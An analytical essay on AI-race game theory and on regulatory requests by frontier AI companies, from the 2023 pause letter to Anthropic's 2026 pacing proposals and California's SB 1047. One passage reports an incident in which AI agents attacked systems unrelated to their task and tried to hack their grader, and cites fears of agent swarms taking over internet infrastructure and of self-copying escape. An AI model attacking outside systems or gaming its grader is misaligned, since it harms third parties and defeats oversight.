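# Does Calling for AI Regulation Discharge a Developer's Share of Responsibility for the AI Race?

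## What is a developer's share of responsibility for an AI race?

An AI race is a contest in which companies build more capable AI faster than they themselves think safe, because each expects to lose customers, investors and influence to the others if it slows down. The companies in the race are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The race is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is sensible for itself but all end up worse off. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applied that idea to AI companies early on, arguing that competition can lead a company to invest less in responsible development than it would without rivals.

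By 2026 the companies were making the argument themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and that developers must improve their models more slowly. He called this pacing, a deliberate limit on how fast capabilities advance, short of a halt. Anthropic immediately committed to one step, embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access inside the company. Amodei left the slowing itself to coordination among companies, some of which would need government support, and then among countries. According to the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced their support.

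Meanwhile the companies kept building, a contrast that TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* drew in its headline. Some developers also oppose actual bills, as they did with California's SB 1047 in 2024. So a company may call the race dangerous, ask for a law, keep racing, and then fight the proposed law. Part of this pattern is what one would expect from a sincere company caught in a race, though it looks like hypocrisy and sometimes may be. A simple game can show which part.

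### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies must each either slow down or race. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one company, counting both its profits and its own stake in avoiding a disaster. The same numbers apply to its rival.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 3 | 1 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 2 |

If its rival slows, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better by 1 either way, so it is the dominant strategy. The rival reasons identically, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if both slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) similarly argues that a developer that accelerates while others hold back may capture the whole market, and one that holds back while others accelerate becomes obsolete.

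If a law imposed a penalty of 2 for racing, a company whose rival slows would get 2 by racing and 3 by slowing. A company whose rival races would get 0 by racing and 1 by slowing. Slowing would then be the better choice whatever its rival does, so both companies would slow and get 3 each, and neither would incur the penalty.

With a penalty of 0.5, both companies still race, and each scores half a point less than before. Racing yields 3.5 rather than 3 if the other company holds back, and 1.5 rather than 1 if it races. A company gains 1 point by racing, so a law with a penalty smaller than that would not stop the race.

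A company in this position can sincerely want a rule that it will not follow alone. Slowing by itself lowers its payoff from 2 to 1, while a rule that binds both companies raises it from 2 to 3. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote two chief executives saying roughly this at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Hassabis answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement."

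The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026, is a plausible real example of a weak rule. It commits them to internal safety controls and outside audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put the accord into a model of three labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each lab bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. When they race, the labs spend half their computing power on making models more capable, and they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At the speed that would serve their joint interest, this takes 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 6 percent. The accord doesn't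 change what each lab gains by speeding up, so it does not slow the race in the model. These figures describe an illustrative scenario and are sensitive to the starting point. If the risk from racing is 25 percent, the slower speed lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

### Companies with other payoffs

The table assumes that both companies would rather slow down together than race together. A company that expects to win may prefer to race. Suppose it scores 3.5 when both race, because it thinks it will probably win. A rule that makes both companies slow down would then lower its score to 3. On these numbers, it has no reason to want the rule. If some law is coming anyway, it does better under a weak one, since a penalty of 0.1 leaves it with 3.4.

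The political scientist Dave Karpf raises this worry about Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He points out that the company asking for a slower race is currently winning it, and is preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies in effect that the company's payoffs are not purely commercial. He maintains that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. We can't tell from the request alone whether a leader that asks for a binding rule is making that sort of sacrifice, rates the danger of the race higher than a score of 3.5 implies, or expects the rule to hurt its rivals more than itself.

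A developer's share of responsibility depends a good deal on how dangerous it believes the race to be. If two companies each do better when both race than when both slow down, they face no dilemma, a situation game theorists call Deadlock. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts out this way, with two unsafe players earning 2 each per round and two safe players earning 1 each. The researchers then add a risk of losing everything, which builds up with unsafe play. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping the loss. Once the risk passes about 13 percent, both players do better if both play safe than if both play unsafe, even though the unsafe move is still the tempting one in every round.

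If the danger is higher still, even a company that races alone may do worse than if it had slowed. If the 4 in the table falls to 2.5, slowing becomes the best answer to a rival that slows (3 against 2.5), while racing remains the best answer to a rival that races (2 against 1). Each company would then slow if it were confident that the other would, so a penalty may be unnecessary. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find this pattern when risk is high relative to the profit from going further, with a firm preferring to stop if and only if its rival stops too. Their later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets two firms change speed at any moment. They find that low danger sustains only racing, intermediate danger can sustain either racing or pacing, and high danger rules out the all-out race. Pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities for a while. *Against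 racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the contest for artificial general intelligence, partly on the ground that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

This difference affects what a racing company can be said to have caused. In the original table, the rival races whatever the company does, so "they would have done it without us" is true. The company still does harm, because its racing takes 2 points from the rival to gain 1 for itself. In the version with 2.5, one company races because the other does. Gan's model falls somewhere between. When one of the three labs cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 percent of computing power to 35, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would bring. On those assumptions, a developer's rivals would do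 most of their racing anyway, but its own racing leads them to do more.

### Blame, restraint and advocacy

That contribution is the basis of what may be called race responsibility, which is what a developer answers for and owes because its conduct helps drive rivals to build faster than is safe. Responsibility here covers blame for what the developer has already contributed, a duty of unilateral restraint (slowing or stopping some development without waiting for rivals or a law), and an advocacy duty to work for a rule or agreement that binds all competitors. Blame is a form of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* calls backward-looking responsibility, which is responsibility for having caused a bad state of affairs. The two duties are forward-looking responsibilities, which charge someone with bringing about a better one.

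To discharge an obligation is to do everything it requires, so that one owes nothing more under it. The requirements differ from case to case.

A developer is to blame for its part in a race only if it contributed to the race, the contribution was wrong, and it had no good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. Even the size of its contribution is hard to measure. In Gan's main calculation, the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs and 75 percent with three, because each added rival makes the others race harder. The third lab adds 22 percentage points, but any of the three can be counted as the third, so the calculation can't be used to divide the blame. In his November essay, Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he argues that a careful leader moves the whole industry towards safer practice and so lowers the total risk. Whether Anthropic was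 wrong, on balance, to add speed depends on whether he is right.

A company that is to blame for part of an AI race has a duty to make amends, which it can discharge by admitting its part, undoing what damage it can and no longer adding to it. Strictly speaking, it can't discharge the blame itself, because blame is a judgment about what happened and not a task.

A later call for regulation cannot by itself cancel a developer's earlier contribution to the race. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) distinguishes duties of reparation, which rest on a person's own previous wrongful act, from duties of beneficence, which rest on the mere fact that we can make others better off. He also thought that, other things equal, we should pay our debts before giving to charity. A developer that sped up the race and now asks for a law may be doing a great deal of good without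 repairing the harm it caused. But if that harm consists of a race that is still running, helping to end it by law may be the best repair available, and the advocacy then counts as reparation to the extent that it actually repairs the harm.

A company discharges a duty of restraint by holding back the model, training run or line of research for as long as the duty requires, whatever its rivals do. Asking for a law is a different act. Whether frontier developers have such a duty is disputed, because restraint by one company is costly and may achieve only a fraction of what a common rule would. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. Reasons like these might outweigh a duty of restraint, but on Ross's view an outweighed duty does not disappear. Someone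 who rightly breaks a promise in order to help a person in distress still recognises a duty to keep the promise.

Calls for regulation fall under the advocacy duty. No company can pass a law, so the duty cannot require success, but it does require more than a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people with forward-looking responsibility must use judgment about how to bring about the better state of affairs, not just complete a list of tasks. The entry describes the philosopher Frank Hindriks's proposed "duty to join forces", which requires people to approach others, persuade them to contribute and become part of a joint effort. A company that publishes an essay in favour of regulation and then pays lobbyists to strip out the penalties has not done this. A company that pressed hard for a rule strong enough to change behaviour may well have fulfilled the duty even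 if it lost, at least until the next opportunity.

### Kinds of rule, and what a company can do with a bill

"Regulation" covers rules that affect a race in very different ways. Transparency rules require a developer to publish or report information such as its safety plans, test results and accidents. They penalize racing only slightly, with a penalty nearer 0.5 than 2, but they can help a great deal where companies would slow down if they could see others slowing. Liability makes a developer pay for harm that its models cause. Its effect depends on how likely the company thinks it is to have to pay, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to sue or be sued. Licensing bars a company from building or releasing a model without a government's permission.

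Outside audits of a developer's safety work can lower the risk without slowing anyone down. When Gan raised every lab's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs raced faster, but the risk still fell from 75 percent to about 54 percent. Combining the same safety effort with a common speed limit lowered the risk to about 4 percent.

Limits on the pace of AI development affect the race directly. An extreme example is the bill Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes it as a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, with a new Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Most proposals mix several kinds of rule. Amodei's November essay, for example, outlines risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking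 over the work of improving itself.

A power that sounds strong but that officials can seldom use affects the race like a small penalty. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a bill in the US Congress that would let the government block a model. According to Politico's account, quoted in Merchant (2026), *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, the government could do so only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a short list of causes. Merchant, a technology journalist, calls the bill "a bad joke", though he acknowledges a more generous reading in which people with real fears want the government to be able to stop the worst cases.

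A company can support a bill, oppose it, or take the formal position "support if amended", which withholds support unless legislators make stated changes. In the game, the effect of that position depends on the changes. Cutting the penalty from 2 to 1.5 leaves slowing the better choice in both columns, and may remove a real defect without undermining the rule's purpose. Cutting it from 1.5 to 0.5 defeats that purpose, though it looks like a similar concession. A company can also stay silent, which is awkward if it has been asking for legislation. Or it can help pay for opposition to a bill without putting its own name to it, by acting through a trade group, an association that lobbies for many firms.

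## What have AI companies asked governments to do?

Since 2023, leaders of AI companies have asked governments for a licensing agency, compulsory safety tests, outside inspectors and a legal limit on how fast AI is developed. In that time, Sam Altman of OpenAI went from proposing a licence to calling prior government approval "disastrous". The requests differ a great deal in how much they would have slowed the company making them, often because of a detail such as where a threshold is set.

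### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The request was unusually specific, with a capability threshold and a minimum length.

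Elon Musk signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and he founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. The pause would have kept OpenAI from training a more powerful model while hardly affecting xAI, which was just starting, had no such model to stop training, and could have spent the six months catching up. But a person who sincerely wanted everyone to stop might also start a company if he expected the others to ignore him, so the timing doesn't settle why Musk signed.

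In September 2026, Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He argued that the models of the day could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception. Slowing down to study their alignment (whether they reliably do what their developers intend) would, in his view, have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers could learn far more from current models, so it is now worth slowing down to gain time.

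That is a reasonable point about research but a weaker one about law. The letter's signatories also wanted developers to spend the pause working with policymakers, and Amodei now counts public deliberation among the uses of extra time. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI can go from "an amusing toy" to something enormously powerful. A six-month head start in 2023 would have helped only a little with that delay.

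### Altman's licensing agency

Altman told a Senate judiciary subcommittee in May 2023, "We think that regulatory intervention by governments will be critical," as quoted in DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. He also said that the United States should act first but that "to be effective we do need something global."

Altman gave more detail when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he wanted a new agency to license all work on models above some level of capability, with the power to revoke a licence. He also wanted safety standards for dangerous capabilities, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the open internet. Finally, he wanted independent experts to audit compliance,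 so that the public would not have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

This was a request for prior approval, and it went further than IBM would go at the same hearing. IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether there should be a new agency, she answered, "I don't think so." Altman told Graham that OpenAI would be enthusiastic about one.

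Whether the licence would have slowed OpenAI depends on the threshold, which Altman left open. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold to set would be an amount of computing power, adjusted as algorithms improve. He preferred one based on what a model can do, and offered two examples "in the spirit of just opining": manipulating people's behavior or beliefs, and helping create new biological agents. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would continue under a lighter framework.

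Altman was clearer about which models would not need a license. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was for the approach to artificial general intelligence, which might take a long time, and not for "what these models are capable of today". So the agency would not have delayed GPT-4 or similar models. Altman also testified that OpenAI had already spent well over six months on safety work between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it, so the tests might not have added much delay either.

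A licence of this kind would eventually have applied to OpenAI, possibly before any other company, because the leading company is normally the first to cross a capability threshold. The proposal is therefore less obviously self-protective than critics of licensing tend to assume. But rivals who crossed the threshold later would also have needed a licence, and an established company with lawyers and safety staff can get one more easily than a new company can.

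Two weeks after the hearing, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not sign. The statement mattered because the heads of three leading laboratories were acknowledging that their product might kill everyone. But they asked for almost nothing. They named no government and proposed no rule, and a company could honor the statement without changing its plans.

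### Amodei's tests

The same subcommittee heard from Anthropic in July 2023. Amodei (2023) made three recommendations in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* The United States should secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the finished models on companies' servers. It should set up a testing and auditing regime. It should also fund research on measuring what models can do, because the science of testing AI was "in its infancy". He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, oversee the process.

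The testing regime was the part that would have bound Anthropic. Amodei compared new AI models to cars and airplanes and wrote that they should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and before release. Evaluators would test models at regular checkpoints in training, so that a developer could deal with a dangerous ability before going further. The tests would first cover biology, cybersecurity and radiological materials. Seven companies, including Anthropic, had just promised the White House that they would do such testing voluntarily. Amodei told the senators that legislation could make the tests compulsory for all models and require models to pass them.

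He also told the Senate in writing that, because AI systems were hard to control even when a developer put safety first, strict standards might cause a "substantial slowdown" in AI development, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped that companies would instead compete to be the first to meet the standards. Even so, he went further than Altman had in May by acknowledging that the law he preferred might slow his own industry a lot.

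The two executives also had different timetables in mind. Altman's licence was for a class of system that was still far off. Amodei thought that within two or three years models might be able to supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon, so a law would have had to be working by about 2025 or 2026. However, he gave no threshold, deadline or penalty, so Congress would have had to set these itself.

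His 2023 position on a slowdown is compatible with his later remark about the pause, though there is some tension between them. A pause stops every developer for a fixed period, whether or not its model is dangerous, while a testing regime delays only a developer whose model fails, and that developer knows what to fix.

### OpenAI in 2025

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to "winning the race for AI" if America followed the European Union and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous", according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 119-143*.

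The question was loaded, and agreeing that heavy-handed approval would be bad does not necessarily mean that Altman rejected every form of approval or opposed safety testing by developers. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarized his answer as a rejection of proposals requiring developers to vet their systems before release, which goes further than the exchange in the official record. But licensing powerful models through an agency that first makes them pass tests is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not mention that he had once proposed such an agency. His other answers were similar. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed NIST to set standards, the other three said yes, while Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." He did agree with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should concentrate on the riskiest uses.

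He justified lighter rules by pointing to competition with China. Just before his "disastrous" remark, he said that American models were the best in the world but that the lead was "not a huge amount of time", and that keeping it would take, among other things, "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Rules that don't slow companies down can still do some good, for instance by making them report accidents, but they can't stop companies from going too fast.

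Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes" of a new administration. That is a guess, but Altman's 2023 reasoning does not explain the change very well. He had wanted to require a licence for models much more powerful than GPT-4. By 2025 models were closer to that threshold, so on his earlier argument the case for an agency should have grown stronger. Someone could consistently hold that Chinese competition now outweighed that case, but Graham had already raised Chinese competition in 2023, and Altman had replied that there must be "some sort of set of controls that do have global effect".

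### Anthropic in June 2026

By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for something close to what Amodei had described three years earlier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every AI model trained with more than a threshold amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's deployment, but only for those four risks and with protections against political favoritism. Companies would also have to guard their models against theft and report safety incidents promptly.

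Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei asked for a federal law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted compulsory testing, which would go beyond the executive order on AI that President Trump had recently signed. Anthropic published two legislative frameworks at the same time, one for frontier AI and one on job losses, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* noted that the company was prepared to back them with significant funding.

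Amodei also explained why Anthropic had spent the previous years asking for less. Its main requests had been transparency laws, export controls on chips and the collection of data on jobs, which "felt like all that was possible" while most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary technology. His second reason was that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. He wrote that when a list of requirements is fixed, the ones that matter very little can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from it.

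This account leaves out his July 2023 testimony, in which he recommended compulsory tests with a pass mark. Anthropic's position thus went from binding tests to disclosure and back to binding tests. Changing position in this way isn't dishonest. He had already acknowledged in the testimony that testing was immature, and he may have come to take the problem more seriously. But the company was asking for rules that would hardly slow it down at a time when, by its own forecast, the danger was approaching.

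Even under the June proposal, a developer such as Anthropic could have gone on building and releasing models as fast as before, as long as its models passed. The government could have blocked a model's deployment, but Amodei did not propose letting it stop a training run. He thought stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps relatively soon, if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes, but he didn't want to propose them before the evidence supported them.

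### The pacing essays

Three months later, Amodei did ask for a slower pace, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

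He set out three steps, each of which involved a request to governments:

- Governments should require all frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic was already promising to do.
- Governments in democratic countries should support companies in agreeing on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this coordination is legally difficult without such support.
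- The United States and other democracies should try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the problem of checking that they comply.

The first step is specific enough for a legislator to draft. It would make a slowdown verifiable but would not directly slow anyone. The second step would slow Anthropic, and Amodei hoped to gain a year or two from it, but he did not specify a rate. He promised that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A common rule is supposed to have that effect, and it also suits whichever company is ahead.

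Employees of frontier developers, like Anthropic's management, called for pacing, and Amodei's essay links to their open letter. But the term was still vague in November, when Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means." He argued that it is very easy to call for pacing AI and much harder to defend a particular mechanism, and warned that without a specific mechanism, policymakers would eventually adopt a flawed version.

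*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* came out on November 30, five weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress, and added some of the missing detail. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the five principles that Amodei wanted in any federal law. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and they would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models. All frontier developers would have to admit embedded evaluators. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

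The second principle goes beyond the June proposal by letting the government block training and internal use as well as commercial release. This matters if the main danger comes from a model that its developer never sells but uses to build a better one. The government could block a model that poses an "unacceptable risk to the public", following a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. If that standard became law, officials could block models far more often than under the narrowly worded bill that Anthropic was circulating in October.

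The speed limit is the most concrete of the new requests. Under Amodei's suggestion, a company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company finishes a new model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep each model out of AI research for about half the time before its successor arrives. The company's staff and older models could carry on the work, but each generation would contribute less to the next. The legal wait would be roughly four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has set itself. In this case Anthropic is asking for a rule stricter than its own practice, as a sincere company in a race might do.

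Amodei also took a position on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting any federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed the new law. A company seeking lenient treatment would usually want a single national rule instead, with protection from lawsuits for those who follow it.

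Amodei's request for restrictions on China has hardly changed since 2023. He wants strong export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to Chinese companies' remote use of data centers, and action against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). These measures would slow Anthropic's foreign rivals and place little burden on Anthropic. He argues that they make the domestic rules feasible, because a country with a longer lead can take more time over safety. The argument is sensible, but it would appeal just as much to a company that only wanted less competition.

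Some critics thought this was still too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, so in his view an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an agreement. Amodei continues to reject a pause. The disagreement is largely about how hard it is to align a superintelligent system. Amodei's domestic law might be enough if alignment takes a year or two of careful work, but on Lifland's view it would not allow enough time.

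### The other companies

Altman, Hassabis and Musk all welcomed the September plan, and by December Mowshowitz had titled a section of his commentary "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". This is a considerable change for Altman, who had asked for regulation that "does not slow us down". But endorsing another company's essay does not commit an executive to its terms. He can support pacing in general and still object to every threshold, waiting period or inspector in a bill.

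The closest thing to a joint position is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no penalties. Amodei notes that it advocated steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in National Review, described the reception of the November principles outside Anthropic as "chilly". Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any such law.

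### Should the leading company design the rules?

Dave Karpf objects to the September essay partly because of Amodei's motives, but mostly because he thinks an industry should not shape its own regulation, even when its leaders mean well. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine. But he argues that Amodei favors only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, and is asking the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

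Karpf applies this argument to embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose enormous fines. Karpf has also seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earn as much, from the same funders who are invested in Anthropic, would hardly be independent, while evaluators who earn a fifth of that for the same work at the next desk would eventually apply for a job at the company. He expects something like the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

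Part of this objection has an answer. Amodei had asked governments in September to make the evaluators compulsory, and in November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company's defection could put the public at risk. The longer waiting period, the power to stop internal training and the refusal of a shield against lawsuits also seem to go beyond what Anthropic already does. Karpf wrote before those proposals appeared. His point about pay still applies, because a law can require evaluators without specifying who employs them or how much they earn.

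The general worry about companies designing their own rules also still applies, even if everyone acts in good faith. A company that writes a rule chooses the thresholds, the tests and the definition of an acceptable risk, and it will naturally choose ones that its own staff find workable. Legislators who know little about the technology may welcome the help. At the 2023 hearing, for example, Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing, and Altman answered that he loved his current job.

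Companies still have reason to speak up, because they know things about their models that nobody else knows. A legislature can accept a company's warning, and even its request for a strict law, while having someone else write the law. That requires people outside the companies who understand the systems well enough to write it. Cohen made a similar point to Stanton when he called for "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies".

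| Company | Date | Request | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (Musk's signature) | March 2023 | Six-month pause on training beyond GPT-4 | Voluntary, with a government moratorium as fallback |
| OpenAI | May 2023 | Licensing agency, safety tests and audits | Revocable licence, for future models only |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | May 2023 | Priority for reducing extinction risk | None |
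| Anthropic | July 2023 | Safety tests during training and before release | A failed test would prevent release |
| OpenAI | May 2025 | "Sensible regulation that does not slow us down" | No heavy-handed prior approval |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Third-party tests for four risks | Government could block deployment |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Embedded evaluators, limits on pace, international coordination | Law for evaluators, agreements for the rest |
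| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | September 2026 | Support for Anthropic's plan | None |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Five principles, including a wait of 60 to 90 days | Government could block release, training and internal use |

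## What did the companies do when California proposed SB 1047?

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, test for catastrophic dangers and answer to the state's attorney general. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, less than a year after Altman and Amodei had asked the US Senate to require safety tests. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for a long list of changes, got about half of them, and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

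### What the bill required

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a new model would be covered only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. After that, a state agency could change the number of operations, but the dollar figure would rise only with inflation. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the day had taken about a tenth of that computing power to train, so the bill was meant for later models.

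The bill concerned only very large harms. It defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. A catch-all clause covered other harms of comparable gravity.

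Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written plan, called a safety and security protocol, to test for and prevent catastrophic harm. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The shutdown duty covered training runs and any copies the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

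SB 1047 would have required the developer, before release, to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It would have barred the developer from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would have barred the developer from stopping employees from telling the state about violations or dangerous models, or punishing them for it.

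The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules for damages and court orders. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could also be fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for a later violation.

The bill did not directly limit the pace of AI development. It had no cap on computing power, no waiting period between models and no requirement to get permission, and the Assembly committee stressed that the bill did not create a licensing regime. In that respect it was weaker than the license Altman had proposed in 2023. A developer with a protocol in place could train a model of any size as fast as it liked. The bill could still have slowed a company indirectly, by making it finish its tests before release or hold back a model that failed them. Published protocols and audit reports would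 also have shown each company how careful its rivals were.

### What changed in August

The bill went through many versions, and in the summer of 2024 companies were reacting to the July 3 text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). On July 23, Anthropic (2024) sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a seven-page letter with the formal position "support if amended". Wiener announced a large set of amendments on August 15, and the bill that passed two weeks later included them.

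| Provision | July 3 text | Anthropic's request, July 23 | As passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Content up to the company | "Reasonable care" against unreasonable risk |
| Main fines on developers | For any violation from 2026 | Before harm, only for a missing, ignored or misrepresented protocol, or imminent catastrophic risk | Only for harm or imminent threat |
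| Court orders | Only after harm or imminent threat; could include deleting the model | Same limits as for fines; secure storage instead of deletion | No harm condition; deletion no longer mentioned |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No new division | No division; nine-member board; existing agency issues guidance |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2028 | No specific request | Yearly from 2026, with binding state rules for auditors |
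| Publication of protocol | Copy to the new division | Redacted version for the public | Redacted version for the public, full copy for the attorney general on request |
| Quality of protocol in court | Left to proposed jury instructions | A factor in judging reasonable care | A factor in judging reasonable care |
| Compliance statement | Under penalty of perjury | No mention of perjury | No mention of perjury |
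| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Cloud providers' customer checks | Required | Removed | Required |
| Uniform price lists | Required | Removed | Removed |
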